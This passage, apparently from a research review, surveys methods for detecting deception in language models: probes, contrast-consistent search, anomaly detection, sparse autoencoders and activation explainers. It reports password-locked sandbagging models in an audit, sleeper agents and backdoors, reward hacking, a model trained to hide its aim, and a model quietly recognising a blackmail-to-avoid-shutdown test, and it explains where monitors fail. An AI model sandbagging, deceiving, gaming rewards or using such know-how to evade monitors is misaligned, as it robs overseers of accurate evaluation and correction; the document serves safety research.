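Cooney and colleagues saw a similar drop on 13 models they had fine-tuned to conceal something. A probe trained on paired instructions had a median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.52 on the fine-tuned models. But the probe also did no better than guessing when they put one of the secrets in an ordinary model's prompt, so the new task may explain much of the drop and the fine-tuning little of it. The threshold seems to have contributed too,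 since the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75.

### The sandbagging audit

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit by the AI Security Institute and its collaborators that came closer to real conditions of use for a probe. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging. The red team had trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to imitate the weaker Llama 3.1 8B unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the red team had made them look suspicious. The blue team used probes trained on paired instructions to be honest or dishonest.

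These probes worked on Cedar, which underperformed on many kinds of test. Its probe scores were clearly higher than a harmless reference model's at both a middle layer and the final one. After the contest, the researchers confirmed that the scores fell when the password restored Cedar's full ability, and that wrong answers alone didn't account for the difference. At tic-tac-toe, however, the probes tended to indicate more deception when Cedar played correctly than when it blundered, which made no sense.

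The probes failed on Oak, which sandbagged only on hacking exercises with tools. Its probe scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had the password. The red team had expected deception probes to struggle on such tasks, because a model can fail at them without stating anything false. The blue team noticed the problem when they told Oak to underperform and the scores didn't rise, so they disregarded that probe.

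Two of the harmless models caused false alarms. The red team had trained Baobab to overuse double negatives and to repeat the options in multiple-choice questions because it had seen deception probes react to such habits, and this probe reacted too. Oak had the same habits. Maple, which sometimes switched languages, scored high against the blue team's small baseline of ordinary conversations, but not against a larger and more varied one. The fifth model, Yew, was the reference model with extra layers that did nothing, and its scores showed no rise comparable to Cedar's.

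So the probes were right about Cedar, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to use the result. The team relied on transcripts and prompting instead, and reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Taylor and colleagues think that checking which tokens the probes reacted to would have given the team somewhat more confidence, but not certainty. A practical drawback of training on staged examples is that when a probe fires on unfamiliar conduct, its users have little basis for deciding whether that conduct or a double negative triggered it.

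After the contest, the researchers trained new probes on examples closer to the misconduct itself, using transcripts in which a model had followed instructions to sandbag. They took these transcripts from Llama 3.1 8B, a weak model they trusted, rather than from the suspects, partly because they had no tasks on which they could be sure a suspect wasn't already sandbagging, so they couldn't have labelled any of its answers as honest. The other reason was that different models respond very differently to instructions to underperform.

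The new probes were about as useful as the old ones. They reacted to Cedar on the hacking exercises and tic-tac-toe, but not on a set of reasoning problems where it was also sandbagging. They missed Oak again, and even on the validation data Oak's scores were lower than the reference model's. Using examples closer in subject to the misconduct didn't help, perhaps because the examples now came from a different model.

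Developers will need a trusted source of labels for any model whose misconduct comes from training. Examples from the suspect model would match its activations best, but developers can label them only if they already know when it misbehaves. Taylor and colleagues add that their suspect models may have been unusual, because training a model to imitate a weaker one may teach it to underperform by reflex, with no sense of doing so on purpose. A model that underperformed knowingly might be easier to catch.

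### A contest on hidden datasets

Researchers usually know their test data while developing a probe, which makes it easy to choose a layer or token that happens to suit that data. In a July 2026 lie-detection contest, the organisers avoided this by scoring nineteen teams' detectors on two hidden datasets, Iris and Notus. The lies in these datasets came from three families of open models, including some fine-tuned versions.

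EleutherAI, an open research group that led for most of the month, reported that the simplest baseline probe supplied by the organisers had an AUROC on Iris of 0.950 for a Qwen model but 0.475 for a Nemotron model. On Notus, the probe's AUROC was between 0.464 and 0.617 for all three model families. A language model that judged only the text was much more consistent on Iris, with an AUROC of at least 0.949 for every family, but it too did little better than guessing on Notus.

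EleutherAI also trained more than ten probes of its own, mostly differences of means, and repeatedly saw good results on the development data fall to chance or below on the hidden sets. After the contest, the team ran the five probes it still had on a broad collection of deception datasets. Each probe did very well on at least one dataset but scored lies significantly lower than honest answers on at least one other. EleutherAI interprets this to mean that the probes find real signals of lying in particular settings, but that those signals play a different role in other contexts. That fits the heterogeneity view better than the idea of a single marker of deception.

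EleutherAI's final entry used a probe that avoided the flaw in Kumar's training data, where only the deceptive examples contained an instruction to lie. The team put the instruction in every example and compared the replies in which the model lied with those in which it stayed honest anyway. Even so, they trusted the probe only when the transcript involved tools and a text-based judge had found no factual claim to check.

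EleutherAI's final entry averaged an AUROC of 0.945 on the validation data, compared with 0.926 for its entry that couldn't read the suspect model's internals. The small gain also reflects a second signal, the model's own preference between "yes" and "no" when asked about its honesty. EleutherAI suspects that the contest favoured text judges because many of its lies concerned facts that a judge could check from its own knowledge. Such a judge would have less to check if a model concealed its aims without misstating any fact.

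### The results by step

The table below lists these results with the earlier ones relevant to the same steps. The figures are not strictly comparable across rows because the studies used different models and different harmless examples.

| Study | Training data | Test data | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar | Instructed lies in plain style | Instructed lies in new styles, largest Gemma model | 1 | AUROC 0.485 at one layer, 0.921 at another |
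| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Paired instructions, honest or deceptive | Role-play, sandbagging, insider trading | 2 and 3 | AUROC 0.96 to 0.999; recall on role-play 73.2% after correction |
| *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* | MASK or simple facts | Chat responses | 2 | False positives can reach impractical levels |
| Moustafa and colleagues | Labelled honest and deceptive replies | Instructed, pressured and trained lies | 2, 3 and 4 | AUROC 0.84, 0.31 and 0.56 at the deeper layer |
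| Luikham | Instructed deception | Spontaneous deception | 3 | AUROC 0.918 |
| Luikham | Spontaneous deception | Instructed deception | 3, reversed | AUROC 0.999 |
| *AgentDecept* | Real agent runs and invented dialogues | Gemini agents' false reports, replayed through GLM | 3, but not from staged data alone | AUROC 0.979; recall 18.9% at 1% false positives, 56.8% at 2% |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | One yes/no pair | Sleeper agents | 4 | AUROC 0.993 |
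| Mahmoud and colleagues | 50 yes/no questions | Six models with backdoors | 4 | AUROC 0.396 to 0.672 |
| Cooney and colleagues | Paired instructions | Models fine-tuned to conceal something | 4 | Balanced accuracy 0.52 |
| Taylor and colleagues | Paired instructions | Cedar and Oak | 4 | Flagged Cedar, missed Oak; false alarms on harmless models |
| Taylor and colleagues | A weaker model's instructed sandbagging | Cedar and Oak | 4 | Flagged Cedar on some tests, missed Oak |
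| EleutherAI | Mostly the contest's development data | A broad collection of deception datasets | Mixed | All five probes ranked lies below honest answers on at least one dataset |

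## Who decides which test cases are real deception

The scores in the table above measure how well each probe agrees with somebody's labels, and different labels would have given the same probes different scores. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in November 2025 that labelling is the main bottleneck in research on detecting deception. They want to detect strategic deception, which means systematically trying to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. They say researchers need examples they can confidently label as strategic deception or as honest, and don't yet have them.

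Real deception is hard to identify because the definition of deception depends on what the model believes and wants. We can often infer an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. Biologists can usually assume that an animal wants to eat or to escape, so they can infer its beliefs from what it does. For a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain, and in an ordinary conversation its only actions are more statements.

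### A reflex can look like a strategy

A stick insect deceives predators with the shape of its body, and an opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. Smith and colleagues count only the poker player's deception as strategic.

A model can deceive without intending to, as an opossum does when it plays dead by reflex. Researchers fine-tuned a model to give wrong answers to any user named Alice, and it was probably carrying out a trained response without trying to make Alice believe anything. Smith and colleagues also question whether sleeper agents intend to deceive.

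A model trained to assess loan applications is harder to classify. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised explicit mentions of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have planned to conceal its reasons, or training may have given it a habit of writing harshly about some people.

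Researchers can sometimes tell habit from strategy by changing the circumstances. A dog that has learned to whine at the door so that it can play outside, and keeps whining when its owner plainly doesn't believe it, is probably acting out of habit. With a model, researchers can edit the prompt to change what it believes about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes. This takes far more work than labelling transcripts automatically. Without this check, a probe could detect every planned deception in a test set and still score poorly because it missed habitual responses that were labelled as deception.

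### Role-play and changed beliefs

Researchers often get deceptive examples by giving a model a deceptive character to play. The model may treat such a prompt as an actor treats a script, saying false things without trying to fool anyone. In one MASK scenario, the model is a secret service agent covering up an incident when the President comes to inspect. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions, describing its own posture and steady voice as though it were writing a story, but the reply still counts as a lie under MASK's rules.

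Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see MASK prompts in real use. All except Gemma rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. The researchers acknowledge that the questions may have drawn attention to how artificial the prompts were. The answers therefore don't show whether a model would treat the prompts as artificial without being asked.

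The insider-trading test has the same weakness, because its prompt gives the model a detailed role as a trading bot called Alpha. The high scores that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report for their probes on this test may therefore reflect role-play rather than conduct the model chose.

An apparent lie is sometimes an awkward attempt to follow instructions. In an early version of one *Liars' Bench* dataset, the prompt contained a question about viruses, a statement that the right answer would help the user build a biological weapon, and an instruction to reply with only a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to deceive the user would probably have left out the explanation, unless it wasn't capable enough to do so.

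A prompt may also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, they found it very hard to make it say otherwise. But after a MASK prompt, the message "You can stop roleplaying now" almost always brought back Gemini's own identity, and it also worked after the prompt "Pretend you are Qwen". They conclude that telling Gemini that it was Qwen may have changed its belief about itself, in which case it was being honest when it called itself Qwen. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a model told that it is Qwen, unlike one told to pretend, has no instruction it can stop following.

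### Three readings of a product recall

In an example from Hopkins and colleagues, the model plays a media relations specialist at Apex Pharmaceuticals, which has recalled a painkiller because of possible contamination. A manager wants the specialist to talk about a packaging defect instead. When a user asks why the recall happened, the model says a packaging defect caused it.

The model may be lying, since the true reason was in its prompt. It may be playing a part, like an actor, without intending to fool anyone. Or it may sincerely believe the company's account while in the role.

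Suppose a test set contains 50 replies like this one, 50 plain lies and 100 plainly honest replies. Two probes both flag 45 of the plain lies and one of the honest replies, but probe A also flags 45 of the press officer's replies, while probe B flags only five. The choice of label then determines which probe looks better:

| Reading of the press officer's reply | Label | Probe A: recall, false positives | Probe B: recall, false positives |
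|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | Deceptive | 90%, 1% | 50%, 1% |
| Playing a part | Left out as fiction | 90%, 1% | 90%, 1% |
| Believing it within the role | Honest | 90%, 31% | 90%, 4% |

Hopkins and colleagues labelled the reply a lie. They instructed their judge model to look for conflicts with the evidence in the transcript and not to infer intent, so it would probably have given the same label on any of the three readings. They acknowledge that the label is wrong if the model's beliefs change with the role. Other kinds of lie were hard to label too. The judge agreed with a human annotator on six of ten sampled lies told in games and seven of ten sampled misleading explanations of the model's own reasoning. The review that changed about a quarter of the labels relied on this judge.

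Researchers could try to narrow down the interpretations by asking the model, outside the role, why the recall happened, though a correct answer wouldn't show what it believed while in the role. They could also tell it that the user has already seen the contamination report. A model trying to mislead the user should then drop the packaging story, while one reciting its lines might not.

The same choice can reverse the results of a real experiment. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested probes on role-play by giving three models 15 personas that reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They count a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if it fits the persona. In their first test, true answers came with an ordinary prompt and false ones with a persona prompt,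 so a probe could succeed by detecting which prompt was used. In the second, both true and false answers came with the persona prompt.

If we assume instead that the model sincerely holds the persona's beliefs, the false answers count as honest and the true ones as lies. Each AUROC in the second test then becomes 1 minus its old value, as the last column shows for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Same persona prompt, labels reversed |
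|---|---|---|---|
| Cooney and colleagues, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.672 |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, paired instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.562 |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.181 |
| von Klinski and colleagues, facts and forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.024 |

The reversed figures don't show that the "Did you lie?" probe detects a persona's beliefs. When a character privately held a false belief but had no instruction to express it, the probe still ranked true answers above false ones, with an AUROC of 0.993. When the wrong answer followed a formatting instruction and the right answer broke it, the AUROC was 0.141, so the probe may mostly detect obedience. But obedience can't be the whole explanation, because on Gemma 4 31B the probe did almost perfectly on both tests and still had an AUROC of 0.171 with the persona prompt.

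### Why the usual workarounds aren't enough

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems and find each useful but insufficient alone. One is to label known falsehoods and ignore intent. Hollinsworth and colleagues do this by telling a judge to assess assertions, not motives. Such examples are easier to produce, but researchers still have to decide whether a wrong answer the model was trained to give contradicts what it believes, whether fiction counts as false, and whether a belief stays the same when the prompt changes.

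Errors in the answer key also make it harder to decide which test cases are real deception. Cooney and colleagues had a model check Llama 3.3 70B's answers in the published version of the biological-weapon dataset, and its results conflicted with 13% of the "honest" labels and 34% of the "lying" labels. If all of those labels were wrong, a perfect lie detector would have an AUROC of only 0.765. The real effect is probably smaller, because a model that abandons its usual answer under pressure contradicts itself even if that answer was wrong.

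Researchers can also take labels from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. When the reasoning states a plan to deceive, the label is usually clear. But researchers who rely on it alone will label a deceptive answer honest whenever the model doesn't write down its plan to deceive. A probe that only detects talk of deception would then score very well, but it could fail on a model that deceives without stating its plans in its reasoning.

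Researchers can also train a chosen belief into a model and then train the model to lie about it. They must then check that the first step worked, which again requires finding out what the model believes, and a model trained to conceal the belief won't confirm it when asked. They can look for the belief's effects in the model's other behavior, as Cooney and colleagues did with models that used feminine forms in French translations while denying that they knew the user's gender.

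In real use, researchers can compare what a model says with what it does, but its actions also have more possible explanations. In 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that the models of the time didn't deceive strategically in such settings. Von Klinski and colleagues cite a 2026 incident report from the AI Security Institute as a case of models manipulating real people to advance their objectives. Such incidents make the danger more concrete, but it is no easier to decide whether they count as deception.

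The remaining option is to hope that probes trained on simple deception also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues object that nobody could currently confirm that this had worked, and a developer would want that confirmation before halting a deployment because of a probe. They don't claim that the probes will fail on strategic deception.

### To prove a lie, someone must already have caught it

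To test a lie detector, researchers need cases in which they know the model is lying. They must therefore show that the model believes the opposite of what it says, which is itself a form of lie detection. This circularity, which Cooney and colleagues point out, limits a test to lies that some other method can detect in at least one setting.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) asks a model about a proposition three times without pressure and treats a consistent answer as the model's belief. Only a statement that contradicts this belief counts as a lie. A model that told the same lie in every setting would therefore pass as honest, because the procedure would record the lie as its belief.

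The method used to check whether test cases are real deception can also favour one kind of detector. Cooney and colleagues confirmed their trained models' beliefs by reading the chain of thought. A judge that also read the chain of thought then had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.50 to 0.65 for the other detectors. They attribute part of that lead to how they selected the cases. They also say that lies one method can detect may be easier for other methods to detect, which would make every detector look better on these tests than it is.

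Probes can't easily establish what a model believes either. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied truth probes to role-playing models, but notes that they may instead track how coherent or likely a statement is. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), a model's internal representation of what is factual flipped back and forth as it played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious. The researchers attribute this to role-play, not to a change in its underlying beliefs. Labeling test cases with either paper's method would mean trusting a probe that nobody had validated on such cases.

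Tests are especially likely to leave out lies that involve judgement. EleutherAI noticed while using AI agents for its own research that an agent could mislead through how it weighs evidence, which fact-checking may not catch.

### Labelling acts by their effects

A developer who wants to prevent harm may not need to know what a model believes. If an agent copies itself to another server, the copying matters whether the agent planned to deceive anyone, acted on reflex or was playing a villain. Cooney and colleagues describe a "weak hope" that requires a detector only to help catch harmful acts, even if it responds to something merely correlated with lying. Researchers can build a test for such a detector by showing that a model carried out the act. Von Klinski and colleagues justify their labels similarly, on the grounds that users read the same false statement whatever produced it.

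This is a strong reply for monitoring, and Smith and colleagues agree that a purely behavioural target may be practical. But labels based on effects can't distinguish malice from error, since a careless model and a saboteur can write the same SQL vulnerability. A probe that caught only the saboteur would score lower for missing the careless model, although the saboteur is more likely to try again.

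Accepting this reply also means giving up what Cooney and colleagues call the "strong hope", that a developer could be, say, 95% confident that a model doesn't believe it has a particular goal. The reply works poorly when the harm comes later. For example, a model that deliberately fails a test of dangerous abilities has done no visible damage when the developer reads the result.

Smith and colleagues suggest a test that needs no labels for individual statements. Two equally skilled players compete in a game that sometimes rewards lying, and only one of them has the lie detector. If the detector works, the player who has it should win more than half the games. But the detector might only have learned which role tends to lie, so researchers would have to try it on other games. They would also be choosing games in which they already understood what a lie could achieve.

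### When a correct alarm counts as a mistake

Labelling test cases by their effects still requires someone to recognise the harm. Human ideas about misbehaviour can therefore influence developers' choice of probe, even if the probe itself contains none of those ideas.

Suppose a test set has 100 transcripts that people recognise as misconduct and 1,000 that they label harmless, 20 of which contain misconduct nobody has noticed. An ideal probe scores all 120 bad transcripts above the rest, and scores the noticed and unnoticed cases alike. Its measured AUROC is 0.99. But at a 1% false-positive rate, the probe may flag only 10 of the "harmless" transcripts, so the developer must set a threshold that excludes half of the unnoticed cases. That threshold also excludes about half of the recognised ones, so the probe's measured recall is about 50%.

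Another probe that detects only the misconduct people recognise could catch all 100 cases with no false alarms. A developer comparing the two would choose this probe and reject the one that could have found the other 20 cases.

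## Whether internals can raise suspicion without human examples

If human examples and labels limit what a probe can find, a developer might try to do without them. Several methods need no written or staged examples of misbehaviour. Contrast-consistent search looks for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. Anomaly detection flags anything that differs from trusted behaviour. Other tools break activations into features or words that a person can read.

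### A probe trained on logic

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which requires yes/no questions but not their answers. The researchers ran each question through a language model twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and stored the activations from both runs. One of the two texts must be true and the other false, but CCS does not determine which.

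They then subtracted the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from all the "No" texts. This removes most of the difference that comes from the last word alone. Finally, they fitted a linear probe that gives each text a number between 0 and 1, intended as the probability that the text is true. Writing p(x+) for the "Yes" version and p(x−) for the "No" version, the loss for each question is

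[p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min{p(x+), p(x−)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would also make this term zero, so the second term penalises a pair unless at least one of its probabilities is near zero. With the second term alone, a probe could label every statement false without penalty.

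| p(x+) | p(x−) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, after a correction for bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a logistic regression trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. In another test, the prompt began with several wrongly answered questions. This made little difference to most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the activations still contained the right answers when the output was wrong.

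The first and last rows of the table have the same loss, so CCS can separate true statements from false ones without determining which side is which. Burns and colleagues scored it using whichever labeling of the two sides was more accurate, which requires knowing the answers. They also describe a way to tell which side is true without labels, using conjunctions. Joining a true statement and a false one with "and" gives a false statement, so the side where the joined statement falls must be the false one.

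### Bananas, sheds and Alice

The more serious objection is that truth isn't the only property with this logical structure. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes/no property of the questions can achieve the best possible loss. For example, a probe could assign p(x+) = 1 and p(x−) = 0 to every question that mentions an animal, and the reverse to every other question. Both terms of the loss would then always be zero, although the probe would have learned nothing about the answers.

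The proof shows only that such probes exist. They may not be linear, and training may not find them. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, therefore tested what CCS finds in practice. They used prompts about whether film reviews were positive or negative, adding the word "Banana" to a random half and "Shed" to the rest. On the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, CCS's accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to chance. In many of the 50 runs, which differed only in their random starting values, CCS perfectly separated the prompts containing "Banana" from those containing "Shed".

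Those words would not appear in a real dataset, so the researchers also tried prompts closer to ordinary text. These described Alice as an expert on film reviews and gave a randomly chosen opinion as hers for each review. CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. The researchers note that the probe might only have been checking whether the answer repeated the word in Alice's sentence. In another test, the prompt described Alice as always answering questions about companies wrongly because she dislikes capitalism, but did not include her answer to the question being asked. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her answer, while the other methods mostly predicted the correct one.

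CCS also made much the same predictions as principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation and ignores logic. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that these methods pick up whatever is most prominent in the activations. The identification problem therefore remains, but prominence, rather than the examples people chose, determines which direction the method finds. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) argues that the subtraction in CCS removes the most prominent difference between the texts, but the next most prominent may not be knowledge.

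The experiments used older models, and a newer model might represent truth more prominently, but the proof doesn't depend on the model. Farquhar and colleagues also expect the problem to persist in methods with stricter logical requirements, because a capable model represents many other people's beliefs, which can also be consistent.

Applying CCS to defection has a further difficulty because CCS searches for answers to questions that a person has to write. A developer could use "Is the assistant acting against the user's wishes?" without the labels that Anthropic's researchers put on their yes/no pairs. But the question would still contain a person's description of misconduct, and the most prominent difference between the transcripts might be the programming language rather than defection.

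### Flagging whatever is unusual

In anomaly detection, a developer collects activations from behaviour they trust, measures how those activations usually vary, and flags new ones that fall outside the usual range. This doesn't even require a question. In principle, it can detect misconduct that nobody has imagined, provided the misconduct makes the activations unusual.

The Mahalanobis distance is a common measure of how unusual an activation is. In its simplest form, the squared distance is found by dividing each entry's deviation from the trusted average by that entry's standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them up. The full version also corrects for correlations between entries. Suppose activations have two entries with trusted averages of zero and standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. The activation (10, 0) has a squared distance of 1, which is ordinary, while (0, 1) has a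 squared distance of 100, although it is much closer to the average in Euclidean distance.

A detector is much less sensitive if it has to check every direction in activation space instead of one. Suppose activations have 4,096 independent, normally distributed entries, each with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance of a harmless text from the mean then averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91, and 1% of harmless texts exceed roughly 4,309. If defection shifts the activation by k standard deviations along one direction, it adds k² on average. To catch half of the defections at a 1% false-positive rate, k must be about 14.6. A linear probe along the right direction would need a shift of only 2.33. Examples of misbehaviour are valuable because they can be used to find that direction, even if the resulting detector ignores others.

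Anthropic's sleeper agents probably had a signal large enough to detect without human examples, since even some random directions separated their prompts well. Results on less conspicuous anomalies are weaker. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested such detectors on the quirky models described earlier, which make systematic errors in certain contexts. On natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), one method that scored a whole batch of cases together had an AUROC of 0.814 on a Mistral model but only 0.571 on a Meta model. When detectors had to score cases as they arrived, most had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.57.

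The best of those detectors reached 0.726, using the Mahalanobis distance at layer 25 of the Mistral model, but its average over all layers was 0.549. A developer without known anomalies to test on would have had no reason to choose layer 25, so the 0.726 result depended on labelled examples.

Most unusual conduct is also harmless. If the trusted set contains only English conversations about programming, a request to translate a Portuguese lease will look far more unusual than an agent quietly weakening a password check in familiar code. A larger and more varied trusted set reduces these false alarms, as it did for the harmless model Maple in the sandbagging audit.

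Anomaly detection doesn't require developers to imagine misbehaviour, but it does require them to confirm that the trusted set contains none, and they do this with the same ideas of misbehaviour they would use to write examples. If a model has sabotaged one kind of task since it was trained and nobody has noticed, the detector will treat that sabotage as normal. Taylor and colleagues faced the same difficulty with the suspect models in their audit.

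*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* used the original version of each model as the baseline, so nobody had to approve individual texts. The developer still has to trust the original model and decide which changes matter, since ordinary training changes activations too.

### Features without names

Sparse autoencoders, which Mahmoud and colleagues used to look for backdoors, learn features without labels. They are trained to reconstruct each activation from a small number of features. Because no one chooses those features in advance, an autoencoder could have one for a kind of sabotage that no one has thought of yet.

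It would be identified only by a number, however, such as feature 31,207. To find out what a feature means, a person or a model reads the texts that activate it most and writes a description. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an overview for general readers from September 2026, reports that this could be very unreliable. Different teams mapping the same model got different features, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to vaguely religious text or to text with no apparent connection. The overview adds that such maps generally failed to beat simpler methods at tasks like lie detection.

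Naming the units inside a model may be getting easier. In *I Can See Everything* (October 2026), thezvi reports that Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main function. A pole is one side, positive or negative, of a single neuron's activity. thezvi calls the work important but thinks the excitement got out of hand. Units with one main function would be easier to describe reliably, but someone would still have to look at a correctly described unit and see a reason for concern.

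In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a Llama model to exploit the biases of a reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and to hide that aim. Simple methods that relied only on questioning the model failed to uncover the aim. A sparse-autoencoder feature related to reinforcement learning was active when the model exploited the biases, but the researchers weren't sure that finding the feature would have helped an auditor. "Related to reinforcement learning" is a fair description of the feature, but it doesn't suggest that the model is doing anything wrong.

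Many monitors built on sparse autoencoders still need labels at the next stage. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, used autoencoder features to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. They trained linear classifiers on these features using labelled texts. As *hacktrace* (2026) points out, the labels recorded whether the hacking version of the model or the control had written each text. A classifier could succeed on such labels by recognising the version, much as the detectors of Lin and colleagues recognised the author. *hacktrace* instead labels each attempt separately, using hidden tests and a judge model, but both depend on someone's account of what counts as cheating.

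In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) automated more of the search. They used a sparse autoencoder to identify misleading features in a model that reads chest X-rays, then trained the model not to rely on them. This worked very well on a dataset where a misleading clue went along with the diagnosis. But telling whether a feature is a sign of disease or an accident of the dataset requires medical knowledge, which the autoencoder's training objective does not supply.

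For reward hacking, the same researchers used a probe for a concept they had already chosen. Booth notes in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that the technique works on the thoughts "researchers have already catalogued". Fel and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Bergen and colleagues as evidence that models represent reward hacking clearly enough for a probe to detect. That helps with a known kind of cheating, but to discover an unknown kind, researchers would need to find something suspicious in the internals before anyone had named the concept.

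### Activations put into words

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. They report that these models matched or beat the best existing interpretability methods on auditing benchmarks.

An activation oracle reintroduces human judgement through its questions and its training examples. A person has to ask it something, and even a broad question like "Is the model hiding anything?" specifies what to look for. The oracle also has to learn from examples with known answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the standard training recipe as a mix of conversations about activations, yes/no classification tasks, and practice at predicting the text before or after the activations. The paper finds faults in the conversations and the prediction task, and proposes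 better conversations and training on the model's own output.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for a question. Their method, developed at Anthropic, uses two models. The verbaliser turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the reconstructor turns that text back into an activation. Training rewards texts from which the reconstructor can rebuild the original activation accurately:

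average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²,

where h is the activation, V the verbaliser and R the reconstructor. No category of misbehaviour appears in this objective. Neither does any requirement that the text make sense to people, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of ordinary text, and added a penalty that helped keep the explanations readable.

The explanations have led to at least one discovery. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations suggested that, well before it wrote any Russian, the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. One prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still switched languages when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. This led them to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses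 in the original language. A developer probably would not have thought to write examples of this mistaken belief to train a probe.

They also found signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was in a test without mentioning it. In one scenario, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It refused on ethical grounds, but the explanations of its activations included phrases such as "safety evaluation context". According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, in 10 of 16 evaluations the explanations indicated awareness of a test in more than 5% of cases, while in most of them the model hardly mentioned it in its visible reasoning. Nobody can check these explanations directly against what the model believed. As indirect evidence, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the signs appeared more often in test transcripts than in real use and became rarer when they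 rewrote the tests to be more realistic.

The explanations also contain made-up details. For example, an explanation of a text about a historical dynasty might name a king the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens, so the researchers read for themes and repetition. This is sensible, but it could lead a reader to dismiss the rarest and most important signals, such as an odd remark that appears only at the token where a model decided to plant a backdoor.

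The training objective may have a similar bias. The explanations recover 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations, and the objective barely rewards recovering a rare signal. Suppose a marker of defection is present in one activation in 10,000 and accounts for a tenth of that activation's squared distance from the average. Leaving it out of every explanation would reduce the variance recovered by about 0.001 percentage points. The verbaliser might describe the marker anyway, because it begins as a copy of the monitored model and may be able to interpret signals it has rarely encountered. But if it didn't, training would do little to correct the omission, and the explanations would show people the most prominent signals, which is also how CCS went wrong.

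### Recognising what one could not have imagined

None of these methods has clearly revealed a kind of misconduct that nobody had described before. The Russian replies were a fault rather than misconduct, and they were visible in the output. Researchers already suspected that models recognise tests. The closest case is probably the audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, where explanations showed unspoken reasoning about how its answers would be graded, though reward hacking was a familiar concern by then. The explanations also helped AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, and the agents could find the root cause without seeing the model's training data, but researchers had planted that cause and already knew the answer.

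The lack of such a case is weak evidence against the methods, because suitable test cases are rare. The post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a small experiment in which a probe worked but was of little use, since the cheating was already obvious from the output. In that experiment, reinforcement learning mostly produced lazy hacks and almost never the clever ones for which a probe would be most useful.

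So with these methods, people use their judgement to interpret the output rather than to write training examples. This is an improvement when they can recognise problems they would not have imagined. In the Russian case, for example, anyone who reads the explanation can see that something has gone wrong.

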